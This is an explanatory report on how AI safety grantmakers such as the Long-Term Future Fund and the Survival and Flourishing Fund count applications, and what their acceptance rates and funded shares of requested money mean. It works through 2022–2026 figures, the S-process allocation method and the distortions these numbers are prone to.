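# Application volumes, requested amounts and acceptance rates at AI safety grantmakers

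## How grant applications are counted

AI safety research, policy work and training aim to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Universities and AI companies fund part of this work, but many independent researchers and young non-profit organisations depend on grants from a fairly small group of donors, foundations and public bodies. Some of these funders publish how many applications they received, how much money applicants requested and how much they granted. Applicants use these figures to judge their chances. Donors use them to judge whether the field is short of money, though the figures are less reliable for that purpose. Both groups need to know what the funder counted, because a single round of grants can produce several quite different acceptance rates.

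### The funders

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled donations and made small grants, many to individuals. EA Funds, which ran it, counts more than 820 grants since 2017 worth just under $35 million, an average of less than $43,000. The LTFF is now closing, and EA Funds has opened a Transformative AI Fund with much the same scope and grants typically below $150,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which describes itself as a "virtual fund", organises the evaluation of applications, and donors then pay for the grants. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined him in 2026. SFF money goes to organisations, and the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists sums from $15,950 to just over $2 million. In the S-process, software turns several evaluators' estimates into grant sizes.

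Lightspeed Grants also used the S-process, as does Lightcone Commons, a newer, related platform that LTFF fund manager Oliver Habryka started. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Lightcone Commons expects to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round, from Tallinn, Moskovitz and other donors. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a much larger grantmaker funded mainly by Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It funds individuals, university laboratories and whole organisations, and in its 2025 call for technical safety research it expected to make grants of $50,000 to $5 million. The UK government's AI Security Institute awards public money to outside researchers. Companies, foundations and individual donors occasionally run one-off calls for proposals.

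Moskovitz's money reaches applicants through at least three of these channels, so the funders' totals do not describe separate pools of money.

### From submission to payment

Some would-be applicants drop out before funders can count them. The University of Southern California's *Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-Process Grant*, a notice to the university's faculty, announced a single slot for the 2025 round and an internal deadline five weeks before the fund's own. Anyone the university did not select never appeared in the SFF's figures.

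Funders start counting applications at submission. Some take a complete application, while others start with an expression of interest (EOI), a short first-stage submission, and invite some applicants to submit a full proposal. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), its call for technical safety research, asked for a 300-word EOI and allowed several per applicant. Open Philanthropy wanted to learn how much demand there was for funding, so it urged researchers to have a low bar for submitting an EOI and told them they could submit one even if they were unsure they would accept a grant. A count of these EOIs therefore measures interest, and is probably well above the number of full proposals the same call would have drawn.

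Funders next check eligibility. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance work excludes projects that aren't likely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI, as well as EOIs that would fit another of its open calls better. Applicants can resubmit those EOIs to the other call, and the funder may then count them twice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) rejects individuals who lack a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and administers money on their behalf. The LTFF had no such rule, so an independent researcher without a sponsor could be counted in its total but not in the SFF's.

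A desk rejection is a refusal at first screening, without a full evaluation. Each funder sets its own criteria for desk rejection. One may desk-reject only applications unrelated to its mission, while another may also reject relevant but clearly weak ones at this stage.

Evaluators then review the remaining applications, either in one pass or by first choosing a shortlist for further review. Percentages published about this stage can be mistaken for acceptance rates. The SFF states that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant, a quick early grant that also guarantees a place in the main round. This percentage covers only applications that reached evaluation, nearly all of which got there by receiving a Speculation Grant, so it doesn't show how many applicants asked for one and were turned down.

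Grant decisions can be more complicated than yes or no. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), an account of eleven months of LTFF grantmaking, describes a $99,330 grant that its main investigator strongly supported and two other fund managers doubted. The decision was made by vote. The account also mentions at least two applications that the LTFF referred to other funders. Open Philanthropy answered some EOIs in 2025 with "revise and resubmit" and kept its form open to those applicants for three months after the deadline. Applicants also withdraw, sometimes because they have found funding elsewhere. Whether a referred, revised or withdrawn application is counted as a refusal, as a second application or not at all depends on how the funder keeps its records, which outsiders seldom see.

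Payment comes last, and a favourable decision does not guarantee it. *Grant Funding Award*, a template letter for grants of Tallinn's money, describes the award as an offer, which the recipient accepts by signing and returning the papers by a set date. Open Philanthropy pays only after legal checks. Payment can also take months. For its 2026 themed rounds, the SFF set application deadlines in June and July and expected some payments as late as March 2027. A funder's payments in one calendar year may therefore be for applications from the year before.

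### The ratios

Each stage produces a number, and a funder or journalist could divide any later number by any earlier one and call the result a success rate. Two kinds of ratio matter most.

The acceptance rate is the number of applications accepted divided by the number received. If a funder receives *N* applications, desk-rejects *D* and accepts *A*, the rate is *A*/*N* when desk rejections count and *A*/(*N* − *D*) when they do not. The funded share of money requested is the amount granted divided by the amount requested.

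A hypothetical round shows how much the results can differ. A funder receives 100 applications requesting $10 million in total. It desk-rejects 20, evaluates the other 80, and grants a total of $1 million to the 16 it accepts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, desk rejections counted | 16 ÷ 100 | 16% |
| Acceptance rate, desk rejections not counted | 16 ÷ 80 | 20% |
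| Funded share of money requested | $1 million ÷ $10 million | 10% |

All of these figures are correct. If the funder had shortlisted 32 applicants, it could also report that half of them succeeded.

The gap between 16% and 20% depends only on the proportion of desk rejections. A funder whose open form attracts many requests outside its remit will have a wider gap than one with strict entry rules, even if both treat serious applicants identically. For applicants whose projects clearly fit the funder's remit, the rate that excludes desk rejections is probably the better guide.

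The 10% funded share is the 16% acceptance rate multiplied by the ratio of the average grant ($62,500) to the average request ($100,000). Two quite different rounds could produce this result. The 16 successful applicants may have requested exactly $1 million in total, in which case each could have received the full amount while more expensive projects were rejected. Or they may have requested $1.6 million, the same average as everyone else, and the funder cut their budgets by more than a third. To tell which happened, a reader also needs the total that the accepted applicants requested.

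Large requests also distort the funded share much more than the acceptance rate. Suppose one of the 84 unsuccessful applicants had asked for $5 million. Removing that application would double the funded share to 20% but raise the acceptance rate only from 16% to 16.2%.

Even the amount requested may be ambiguous. Some forms ask for both a default request, the amount an applicant normally seeks, and a maximum request, the most the applicant could use. Dividing the amount granted by the maximum request gives a lower funded share than dividing it by the default. Requests can also change during evaluation. Zhang and colleagues describe an applicant who first asked for a year's stipend, found other funding for most of that year while the LTFF was still deliberating, and then asked for the remaining $17,000. The LTFF granted that amount, which covered all of the revised request but only part of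 the original one.

### Money recommended, awarded and paid

The numerator of the funded share is also ambiguous, because it can be the money evaluators recommend, the money the funder formally awards, or the money already paid to the recipient. Funders use words such as "granted" and "distributed" for more than one of these.

From May 2023 to March 2024, the LTFF accepted 159 of 825 applications (19.3%), or 159 of 672 (23.7%) excluding the 153 desk rejections. Zhang and colleagues publish both rates, which few funders do. They report that the fund recommended $6,290,550 in grants and paid $5,363,105, about 85% of that amount, and they count 141 grants paid. Dividing those 141 grants by the 825 applications gives 17.1%, but this is a rough figure because some payments may be for grants approved before May 2023. Zhang and colleagues do not break down the difference between the amounts recommended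 and paid. Some recipients may have declined their grants or found money elsewhere, and some payments may have fallen outside the eleven months. The report also does not state how much money the 825 applicants requested, so the share of requested money that was funded is unknown.

The 19.3% acceptance rate also covers a period in which the standard for funding changed. The LTFF raised its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it would make a grant, until about September 2023 and later lowered it. Two equally good applications could therefore have received different decisions depending on when the fund evaluated them.

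The gap between recommendations and payments was much wider in SFF's 2025 round. The fund announced recommendations of $34.33 million, of which recipients had already received $6.15 million as Speculation Grants. Another $9.71 million, the sum of two lines in the announcement, was in matching pledges, which the donor pays only if the recipient raises money from others. The remaining $18.47 million was still awaiting payment. SFF said some recommendations might never become grants if Tallinn found them too difficult or slow to finalise. Less than a fifth of the total had therefore been paid when the round was announced. Most of the rest may well have been paid later, but comparing the full $34.33 million with another funder's payments could overstate how much SFF recipients had received.

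### What funders publish

Funders publish data voluntarily, and what they release varies by funder and year. They publish lists of grants much more often than counts of refusals. EA Funds promises quarterly reports on its Transformative AI Fund, broken down by cause area, grant size, impact assessment and other categories, but it did not specifically promise application counts in its launch announcement. Lists of grants can also be incomplete. During the eleven months above, 13 LTFF grantees asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, which totaled $529,819, so the public entries omit about a tenth of the money.

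One applicant can account for several applications. The SFF lets universities and large organisations submit more than one, provided that each comes from a distinct project with its own plan. In 2025 the Agent Foundations Field Network, a research group, received two recommendations, for $165,000 and $79,000. Duplication across funders is harder to spot. When the Long-Term Future Fund decided to close, it copied almost all its open applications into Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' permission. It continued to consider them for its own remaining money and said it might also pass promising ones to the Transformative AI Fund. A single request could therefore appear in three funders' totals, and adding those totals would overstate the number of projects seeking money.

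Many public counts are also imprecise. If a funder announces "800+ applications" and 40 grants, the acceptance rate is at most 5% (40 ÷ 800), but it would be 4% if there were 1,000 applications. A plus sign after the number of grants, as in EA Funds' "820+", would give a minimum rate instead, if a matching count of applications existed. When both numbers have plus signs, the true rate could be higher or lower than the one calculated from them.

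## The Long-Term Future Fund, 2022 to 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) published acceptance rates for two consecutive periods, and the second rate was about half the first. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) covered January 2022 to April 2023, and Zhang and colleagues covered May 2023 to March 2024.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications received | not published | 825 |
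| Acceptance rate, desk rejections counted | 37.4% | 19.3% (159 of 825) |
| Acceptance rate, desk rejections not counted | 50.0% | 23.7% (159 of 672) |
| Money recommended | $13.0 million | $6.29 million |
| Money paid | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Grants paid per month (calculated) | 20.4 | 12.8 |
| Average grant paid (calculated) | $37,200 | $38,000 |
| Money requested | not published | not published |

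Bergal and colleagues also give a headline total of $12.6 million for the first period, but don't explain how it relates to the $12.16 million they list as paid out. Based on the lower figure, monthly payments fell 36%, from $760,000 to about $488,000. The average grant hardly changed, so the fund cut back by making fewer grants.

These rates also cover applications outside AI safety. The LTFF's remit included pandemics and other long-term risks, and its grants in the first period included $200,000 for the founders of Manifold Markets, a forecasting platform, and $22,000 for meetups of readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. Neither source includes a separate rate for AI safety, so an AI safety researcher's chances may have been better or worse than the average.

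### More applications or fewer grants

An acceptance rate can fall because the funder accepts fewer applications or because it receives more. Distinguishing the two requires the number of applications in both periods. For the first period, Bergal and colleagues give only monthly averages of 69 applications in 2022 and 90 "so far in 2023". Twelve months at 69 and four at 90 make 1,188 applications, or about 74 a month.

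Dividing the 327 grants paid by the 37.4% acceptance rate gives another estimate of the total, about 874 applications, or 55 a month. This assumes that the fund paid every grant it accepted.

| | First period, estimated from monthly averages | First period, estimated from grants paid | Second period, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,188 | 874 | 825 |
| Applications per month | 74 | 55 | 75 |
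| Applications accepted | 444 | 327 | 159 |
| Accepted per month | 28 | 20 | 14 |

With the estimate of 1,188 applications, monthly volume rose by only 1% between the periods, and fewer acceptances explain nearly all of the fall in the acceptance rate. With the estimate of 874, applications rose from 55 to 75 a month while acceptances fell from 20 to 14, and the two changes mattered about equally. The rise in applications alone would have lowered the rate to 27%, and the fall in acceptances alone to 26%.

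The higher estimate is probably closer to the number of applications received. One fund manager said the fund evaluated more than 1,000 in the first period, which is hard to reconcile with 874. Another roughly counted 911 applications in calendar year 2023, or 76 a month, so volume does not seem to have risen sharply after April.

The higher estimate, however, doesn't fit the published acceptance rate. If the fund accepted 37.4% of 1,188 applications, it accepted 444 but paid only 327. The fund recommended only $0.84 million that it did not pay, so the other 117 grants would have averaged about $7,200, compared with $37,200 for paid grants. More likely, the fund calculated the 37.4% on fewer than 1,188 applications, perhaps leaving out those that applicants had withdrawn or that were still awaiting a decision. The manager who counted 911 applications for 2023 did include withdrawn ones. If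 the 825 in the second period also include them, the two published rates are not quite comparable, and the real fall was smaller than the published one.

Dividing grants paid by applications received avoids part of this problem. This rate fell by 38%, from 27.5% in the first period (327 of an estimated 1,188) to 17.1% in the second (141 of 825). Almost all of that fall comes from the smaller number of grants. The published rate, with desk rejections counted, fell by 48%.

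Calendar-year figures are rougher, but they also suggest that the acceptance rate fell mainly because the fund made fewer grants. Linchuan Zhang, posting as Linch (2023) in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, put the fund's 2022 total at about 250 grants worth about $10 million. At 69 applications a month, that would be about 30% of the year's applications. For 2023, the rough count was 196 grants from 911 applications, or 21.5%. Grants fell by about 22% between the two years, while applications rose by about 10%.

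Applications had grown fastest earlier. Bergal and colleagues report an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021, about half the 2022 level. The acceptance rate doesn't seem to have fallen much as applications doubled. A manager who joined in January 2022 said, of grants made before then, that a rate of about 50%, excluding desk rejections, was normal for the fund. The rate for the next sixteen months was also 50.0%. While the fund had enough money, it could make more grants as applications grew. Asya Bergal, its chair until 2023, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that it made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 between March 2022 and March 2023.

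### Desk rejections and spam

In the first period, the fund rejected about 25% of applications at first screening, since the two published rates imply that 74.8% passed (37.4% divided by 50.0%). In the second period, it rejected 153 of 825 at that stage, or 18.5%.

This is surprising, because one of the managers partly blamed the lower acceptance rate in 2023 on a growing number of spam applications. If the fund had been catching more spam at the first screening, the desk-rejected share should have risen. The number of desk rejections per month did not rise either. It was either 14 or 19 in the first period, depending on the estimate of applications, and 14 in the second.

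The manager may still have been right. The manager was comparing 2023 with earlier years, and the first period includes January to April 2023, so spam may have increased before May. Some of the newer spam may also have looked relevant enough to pass the first screening.

Alternatively, the fund may have screened less strictly. In 2022, a manager who did not handle desk rejections said most were for work with little connection to the long-term future, such as animal shelters and global poverty projects, and knew of no formal policy. Without one, practice could easily have shifted as new people joined. The fund has not published enough to decide between these explanations.

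A change in screening would have made little difference to the acceptance rates. If the fund had desk-rejected 25.2% of applications in the second period too, it would have evaluated about 617 instead of 672, and its 159 acceptances would have been 25.8% of evaluated applications instead of 23.7%. Screening would account for only about two percentage points of the 26-point fall. The acceptance rate for all applications, including desk rejections, would still have been 19.3%.

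### The funding bar

In 2022 one of the fund's managers told prospective applicants that a lack of great applications limited the fund more than a lack of money did. At the end of that year the LTFF raised its funding bar because less money was available for work on the long-term future. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022, assuming that the managers' numerical ratings were consistent over time.

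The fund restricted its grantmaking a second time in 2023. By early July it had just under $1 million in reserve, after spending about $1 million a month that spring. While it tried to raise more money, it put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants above its funding bar.

If applications were of similar quality in both periods, the first rise in the bar could by itself account for most of the drop in grants. The fund made about 250 grants in 2022, or about 21 a month, and removing 28% of them leaves about 15 a month. In the second period, it accepted 14.5 applications and paid 12.8 grants a month.

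Permanently rejecting the bottom 40% would have reduced the number further, to about 9 a month, but the fund stayed well above that. Small donors used up all of a matching offer from Open Philanthropy, and by the time Zhang and colleagues published their account, the bar had returned to about its early-2023 level. Applicants around the September 2023 peak probably had a lower chance of acceptance than the 19.3% average.

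The calculation depends heavily on the assumption about quality. Applicants may have become weaker as the fund became better known, which would lower the acceptance rate even if the fund's standards stayed the same. After the fund began to advertise more in an earlier period, a manager reported that one round had brought in more good applications than any before it, but that they made up a smaller share of the total. The fund has not published ratings for 2022 and 2023 that would show whether this happened again.

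The fund's standards also did not change equally for every subject. Zhang and colleagues say the fund became stricter about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, because other organisations were now funding and hiring in that area. The fund could therefore reject an applicant in this field partly because money was easier to find elsewhere.

The hold also makes it unclear which period some applications were counted in. In the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, an applicant who had applied at the end of April reported receiving neither a rejection nor notice of a hold. The fund may have counted such an application in the first period, when it arrived, or in the second, when the fund reached a decision. Even without a hold, many applications were pending at any time. Bergal gave a median response time of 29 days for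 the first period but a mean of 54 days over the fund's whole history, which she called very unstable. At 75 applications a month, a mean of 54 days implies that about 130 were waiting at once.

### Before 2022 and after March 2024

The 2023 rate was low for the fund, but probably not unprecedented. In one of its early rounds, the LTFF funded 23 projects from what a questioner understood to be almost 100 applications, or a little over 23%. A fund manager replied that the fund had passed over some plans that had seemed good because assessing the people behind them would have taken more time than was available. The acceptance rate seems to have risen from there to its 2022 level before falling again, though the early figure is too vague to establish a trend.

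The LTFF appears to have published no acceptance rate for its grantmaking after March 2024, a period of more than two years before the fund closed.

The fund's website once summarised recent applications. Granted AI's *Long-Term Future Fund grants*, a listing copied partly from the fund's old page, includes the heading "Stats for the last 1000 applications received" but none of the numbers. The fund's page now has only a closure notice, EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, with a link to a legacy version. Anyone who finds an old quotation of the statistics would need to know its date, because the figures would have changed continually. At 75 applications a month, the last 1,000 would cover about thirteen months.

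The fund has made more than 820 grants over its lifetime, totaling just under $35 million. The two periods above account for 468 of those grants and about $17.5 million, which leaves roughly 350 grants and $17.5 million for the years before 2022 and after March 2024 combined. The lifetime totals do not fill the gap, because they do not separate those years or include the number of applicants the fund turned down.

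There also appears to be no published total for the money requested in any period, so the funded share cannot be calculated. The average grant of about $38,000 is a poor estimate of the average request, because the fund influenced how much people asked for. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, described using "industry stipend minus 30%" as a guide when setting stipends, partly so that applicants could work out what to expect. A researcher who followed the guide would have requested less than one who asked for a full industry salary, which would have lowered the total requested.

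### Closure and the Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds announced the LTFF's closure and the launch of its successor on 11 August 2026, according to the forum page *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, explained in the closing announcement that the managers had other work they considered more valuable, and that several other funders now ran large grant programmes in AI safety. The LTFF did not close for lack of money, as it still had about $3.7 million, nearly four times its reserve in July 2023.

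Another reason Parikh gave was that some of the grants he was most excited about, to individuals, companies or work close to policy, were legally complicated for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. Over time he found himself adjusting what he was willing to consider to suit the charity's constraints. Some applications that the managers rated highly may therefore have been rejected for legal or reputational reasons, and the published acceptance rates don't distinguish these rejections from others.

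The managers reserved about $2.8 million of the remaining money for existing applicants and other long-term projects, much of it through Lightcone Commons, which has since decided its first round. The other $0.9 million or so went to the new Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant. That would last less than two months at the rate the LTFF paid out money in 2023 and early 2024, so the number of grants the new fund can make will depend on how much more it raises.

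The new fund accepts applications at any time and rarely makes grants above $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. It has a full-time team, whereas the LTFF relied mostly on part-time managers. Its scope is also narrower, and for now it considers biosecurity and nuclear projects only where they involve AI. Its acceptance rate would so be closer than the LTFF's was to a rate for AI safety applications alone, but the two funds' rates would not form a continuous series.

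EA Funds expects to publish the first quarterly report on the new fund before the end of 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December. The totals in these reports are to include grants left out of the fund's public database, so they should be more complete than a list of named recipients. EA Funds has also said it will publish figures on its response times. It has not specifically committed to reporting application counts, desk rejections or the amount of money requested.

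## The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended money for almost three quarters of the proposals its evaluators considered in 2025, while the highest acceptance rate the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) published was 50%. However, SFF's figure excludes applicants SFF turned away before evaluation, and it counts a recommendation of $15,950 the same as one of $2 million.

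### How the S-process divides the money

In an S-process round, a funder, usually Jaan Tallinn, delegates much of the decision to recommenders, the people who evaluate the applications. They don't vote, and they don't propose grant sizes directly. The "S" stands for "simulation", and the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. For each application, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve falls to zero where the recommender thinks more money would be useless.
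2. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves.
3. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing the value of letting each of them direct another dollar. These curves determine how much money each recommender controls.
4. The software simulates the recommenders taking turns. At each turn it gives a small sum, such as $1,000, to the application where that recommender values the next dollar most, given what the application has already received.
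5. In the 2025 round, the funder could also adjust the final amounts.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $30,000 each and give it out $10,000 at a time. The table shows how much each of them values each successive $10,000 for three invented applicants.

| Applicant | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Arbor | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 0 |
| Birch | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 4, 2, 0, 0 |
| Cedar | 0 | 9, 7, 5, 3 |

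Ana gives her first $10,000 to Arbor (10) and Ben gives his to Cedar (9). They do the same on their second turns (8 and 7). On the third, Ana still prefers Arbor (6) to Birch (5), and Ben still prefers Cedar (5) to Birch (4). Arbor and Cedar end up with $30,000 each. Birch gets nothing, although it is the only applicant that both recommenders value.

If Ana and Ben each had another $10,000, Ana would give hers to Birch, because Arbor's fourth $10,000 is worth only 4 to her. Ben would then choose Cedar's fourth $10,000 (worth 3 to him) over Birch's second (worth 2). Arbor would have $30,000, Birch $10,000 and Cedar $40,000. The acceptance rate would rise from two in three applicants to all three without anyone changing their opinion of an applicant. SFF similarly extends its own simulation in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which lists recommendations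 beyond the money Tallinn provided.

An accepted applicant is therefore one that at least one recommender considered the best remaining use of money at some point. Ana thinks Cedar is worthless, but she can only try to persuade Ben otherwise. Grant size is a better measure of an applicant's support than acceptance is, since Birch's $10,000 and Cedar's $40,000 both count as acceptances.

Grant sizes depend on how well recommenders draw their curves. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by a recommender from the 2026 round, describes a colleague who initially assigned no value to money beyond $1.7 million for any applicant. The colleague raised the limit for some applicants after the author objected. Someone who may have been that colleague replied that the limit made more sense in context.

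### The 2025 round

Twelve recommenders took part in 2025: six on a Main Track, three on a fairness track and three on a freedom track. The software added a simulated recommender, called the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which used the average of everyone's curves.

The head of Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the rounds, said in a reply to *SFF is very suboptimal* that there were about 120 proposals. The fund's list of recommendations has 88 entries. SFF says the list covers "most" of its recommendations, but the amounts add up to the full $34.33 million, so it is probably complete. Some people count 89 organisations, which makes almost no difference to the acceptance rate.

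| Measure, 2025 round (calculated) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entries recommended, as a share of proposals evaluated | 88 ÷ about 120 | about 73% |
| Entries recommended more than their early grant, as a share of proposals evaluated | 78 ÷ about 120 | about 65% |
| Average recommendation | $34.33 million ÷ 88 | $390,000 |
| Median recommendation | middle of the 88 entries | about $240,000 |

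The first rate is approximate because the organisers rounded the number of proposals. It would be 77% with 115 proposals and 70% with 125.

The success rate for organisations can also differ from the rate for proposals, because some organisations submitted more than one. An organisation that succeeded with one of two proposals has a success rate of 50% by proposal and 100% by organisation. The list has 86 organisation names, since the Agent Foundations Field Network and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, each have two entries. It has 85 if the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund, which appear separately, are counted as one. SFF has not said how many organisations submitted the 120 proposals, so the share of organisations that succeeded is unknown.

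The second rate is lower because ten of the 88 entries gained nothing beyond the Speculation Grant they already had. Main-round recommendations include these early grants. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for instance, counts as a success even though its final recommendation of $85,000 was less than the $235,000 Speculation Grant it already had.

The eight largest recommendations, all above $1 million, made up a third of the money, and the smaller half of the list made up 15%. For 30 of the 88 entries, all the money came from one track, with nothing from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, for example, received its whole $400,000 recommendation from the Main Track. Many applicants evidently needed support from only a small part of the panel, although the published figures don't separate the recommenders within a track.

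SFF had estimated it would distribute $10 million to $20 million, and the total was 72% above the top of that range. Much of the excess came from the Freedom Track, whose recommenders allocated $13.99 million, compared with an estimate of $2 million to $4 million. The Main Track also exceeded its estimate, while the Fairness Track, at $1.8 million, fell short. Recommenders could fund proposals from any track. Applicants could not know how much money each recommender would control, because the funder decided this only at the end.

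The list also includes work outside AI safety. SecureBio and SecureDNA, which work to prevent engineered pandemics, received recommendations of $2.25 million between them.

### Matching pledges

SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025. Each pledge has a maximum and a set rate at which it matches outside donations. To collect a $994,000 pledge in full, a recipient needs about $331,000 in outside donations at a rate of 3 to 1, or almost $2 million at 0.5 to 1.

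The pledges came to $9.71 million, or 28% of the $34.33 million total. Of this, $8.83 million was spread over 29 of the 88 entries, and the other $0.88 million consisted of pledges that SFF had first made as Speculation Grants. The other $24.62 million of the total did not depend on outside donations.

Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, a research organisation, had one of the eight largest recommendations, at $1,014,000. All but $20,000 of it was a matching pledge, which depended on the organisation raising money from other donors, so the total is not comparable to an ordinary grant of the same size.

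Pledges also affected the size of recommendations. The software boosted applicants who accepted pledges because it counted the good that the outside donations would do. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, organisers explained the details to the 2026 recommenders only at the very end, and several probably left the settings at their defaults. If so, some recommended amounts reflect the default settings more than the recommenders' judgment.

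### The gate before the round

An application normally reaches the recommenders only after winning a Speculation Grant. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators who decide on these grants. Speculators weigh SFF's mission and Tallinn's priorities along with their own reasons. For the 2026 round, an applicant had to receive a Speculation Grant within two weeks of the 22 April deadline. A recommender can also add an application directly, but SFF says this is rare.

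SFF's figure of over 95% refers to evaluated applications, but the listing site Granted AI restated it as a grant "awarded automatically to over 95% of applicants". The word "automatically" may come from SFF's statement that its application form automatically submits a request for a Speculation Grant. A Speculator still has to approve the request.

The two percentages can be far apart. Suppose the Speculators approve 192 requests and recommenders add another 8 applications, so that 200 reach evaluation. Of those 200, 96% have a Speculation Grant. The share of all applicants who received one depends on how many applied:

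| Applications submitted (hypothetical) | Refused at the gate | Evaluated applications with a Speculation Grant | All applicants with a Speculation Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 10 | 96% | 91% |
| 400 | 200 | 96% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 96% | 19% |

SFF does not appear to have published how many applications it refused in any round. The organisers have described a "flood of applications" facing both Speculators and recommenders, which suggests that refusals are common.

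The 2025 rate of 73% covers only proposals that passed the gate, and the rate for all applications can't be calculated without that number. If half of all applications passed, about 37% of applicants received a recommendation, and if a quarter passed, about 18% did. The 73% is most comparable to the LTFF rates that exclude desk rejections, but SFF's gate is probably much stricter than a check for irrelevant applications, since most proposals that pass it win a grant.

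Nearly all of the about 32 proposals that received no recommendation in the 2025 main round had probably already won an early grant or pledge. If the 95% figure held that year, fewer than six of the 120 proposals lacked a Speculation Grant, and the six successful entries that show none would already account for all of those. SFF's published total does not seem to include the early money for unsuccessful proposals, because the $0.59 million it lists as paid in excess of recommendations matches seven of the successful entries exactly.

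For a new applicant, the Speculators' decision may matter more than the recommenders'. Applicants the Speculators turn down usually get nothing, while most of those they approve receive at least a small grant.

### Two hundred proposals in 2026

About 200 proposals qualified for the 2026 main round, two thirds more than in 2025. Speculators approved over $8 million in April and May alone. Successful proposals in 2025 received $7.67 million in Speculation Grants.

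SFF estimated that it would distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* lists $10 million to $20 million for the Main Track, and the fairness and freedom tracks bring the main round to between $14 million and $28 million. The rest is for separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. In 2025, SFF recommended an average of $286,000 per evaluated proposal. Matching that average for 200 proposals would require about $57 million, about twice the upper estimate for the main round.

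| | 2025 round | 2026 main round |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals evaluated | about 120 | about 200 |
| Estimated total | $10–20 million | $14–28 million |
| Total recommended | $34.33 million | not found |
| Proposals each recommender had to form an opinion on | 50 | 50 |
| The same, as a share of all proposals (calculated) | 42% | 25% |
| Average opinions per proposal at that minimum, with 12 recommenders (calculated) | 5 | 3 |

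The number of recommenders and the minimum workload stayed the same, so each proposal was likely to get less attention. *SFF is very suboptimal* reports that organisers asked recommenders to spend one hour scoring their interest in 150 to 200 applications, or 18 to 24 seconds each. It says this was not feasible and that the required work took much more than the advertised 30 hours. Its author probably read no application in full, and recommenders often relied on AI summaries. Another recommender from the same round endorsed the criticism.

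The organisers replied that recommenders had to skim all 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and could use the software to mark their interest and divide up the proposals. They said that a bug in the skimming task had affected three proposals, and that they fixed it within a day of the report. They did not dispute that the workload had grown. The author blamed much of the burden on the long application form, which the organisers defended as a way to discourage low-effort submissions.

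The two accounts mostly agree on the facts. The job can require a minimum of 50 opinions and still take far longer than 30 hours, especially for recommenders who want to do it well. The S-process can tolerate thin coverage better than a majority vote could, because a proposal needs only one enthusiastic recommender. But that recommender has to notice the proposal first, and a score given after 20 seconds is likely to depend heavily on the applicant's reputation and summary. A little-known applicant may therefore have had a worse chance in 2026 than an equally good one did in 2025, even with the same amount of money available.

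SFF was also working out new eligibility rules during the round, partly to keep advocacy projects from receiving a large share of the money. SFF may therefore reject some of the 200 proposals for reasons unrelated to their quality, after recommenders have spent time on them.

SFF expected to announce the main round's recommendations in September 2026 and those of the three themed rounds by the end of November. Neither set appears to be public as of early December. If SFF again recommends 88 proposals in the main round, the acceptance rate will be 44%. To match the 2025 rate, it would have to recommend about 147.

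### Rounds from 2019 to 2024

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives the amount SFF distributed in each earlier round and the estimate it made beforehand.

| Round | Estimate | Total distributed or expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, fourth quarter | $1–2 million | $2.01 million |
| 2020, first half | $0.8–1.5 million | $1.82 million |
| 2020, second half | $2.5–3 million | $3.63 million |
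| 2021, first half | $9–10 million | $9.76 million |
| 2021, second half | $8–12 million | $9.61 million |
| 2022, first half | $5–10 million | $8.06 million |
| 2022, second half | $8 million | $10 million |
| 2023, first half | $10 million | $21 million |
| 2023, second half | $9–21 million | $21.29 million |
| 2024, main round | $5–15 million | $19.86 million |
| 2024, secure AI hardware | $1–4 million | $4.1 million |

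No total fell below the low end of its estimate, and most exceeded the high end, although the total for the second half of 2023 includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants. Applicants who judged their chances by the estimates would usually have been too pessimistic. The 2026 estimate may also be too low, but the main round's total would have to exceed it by much more than usual to keep up with the number of proposals.

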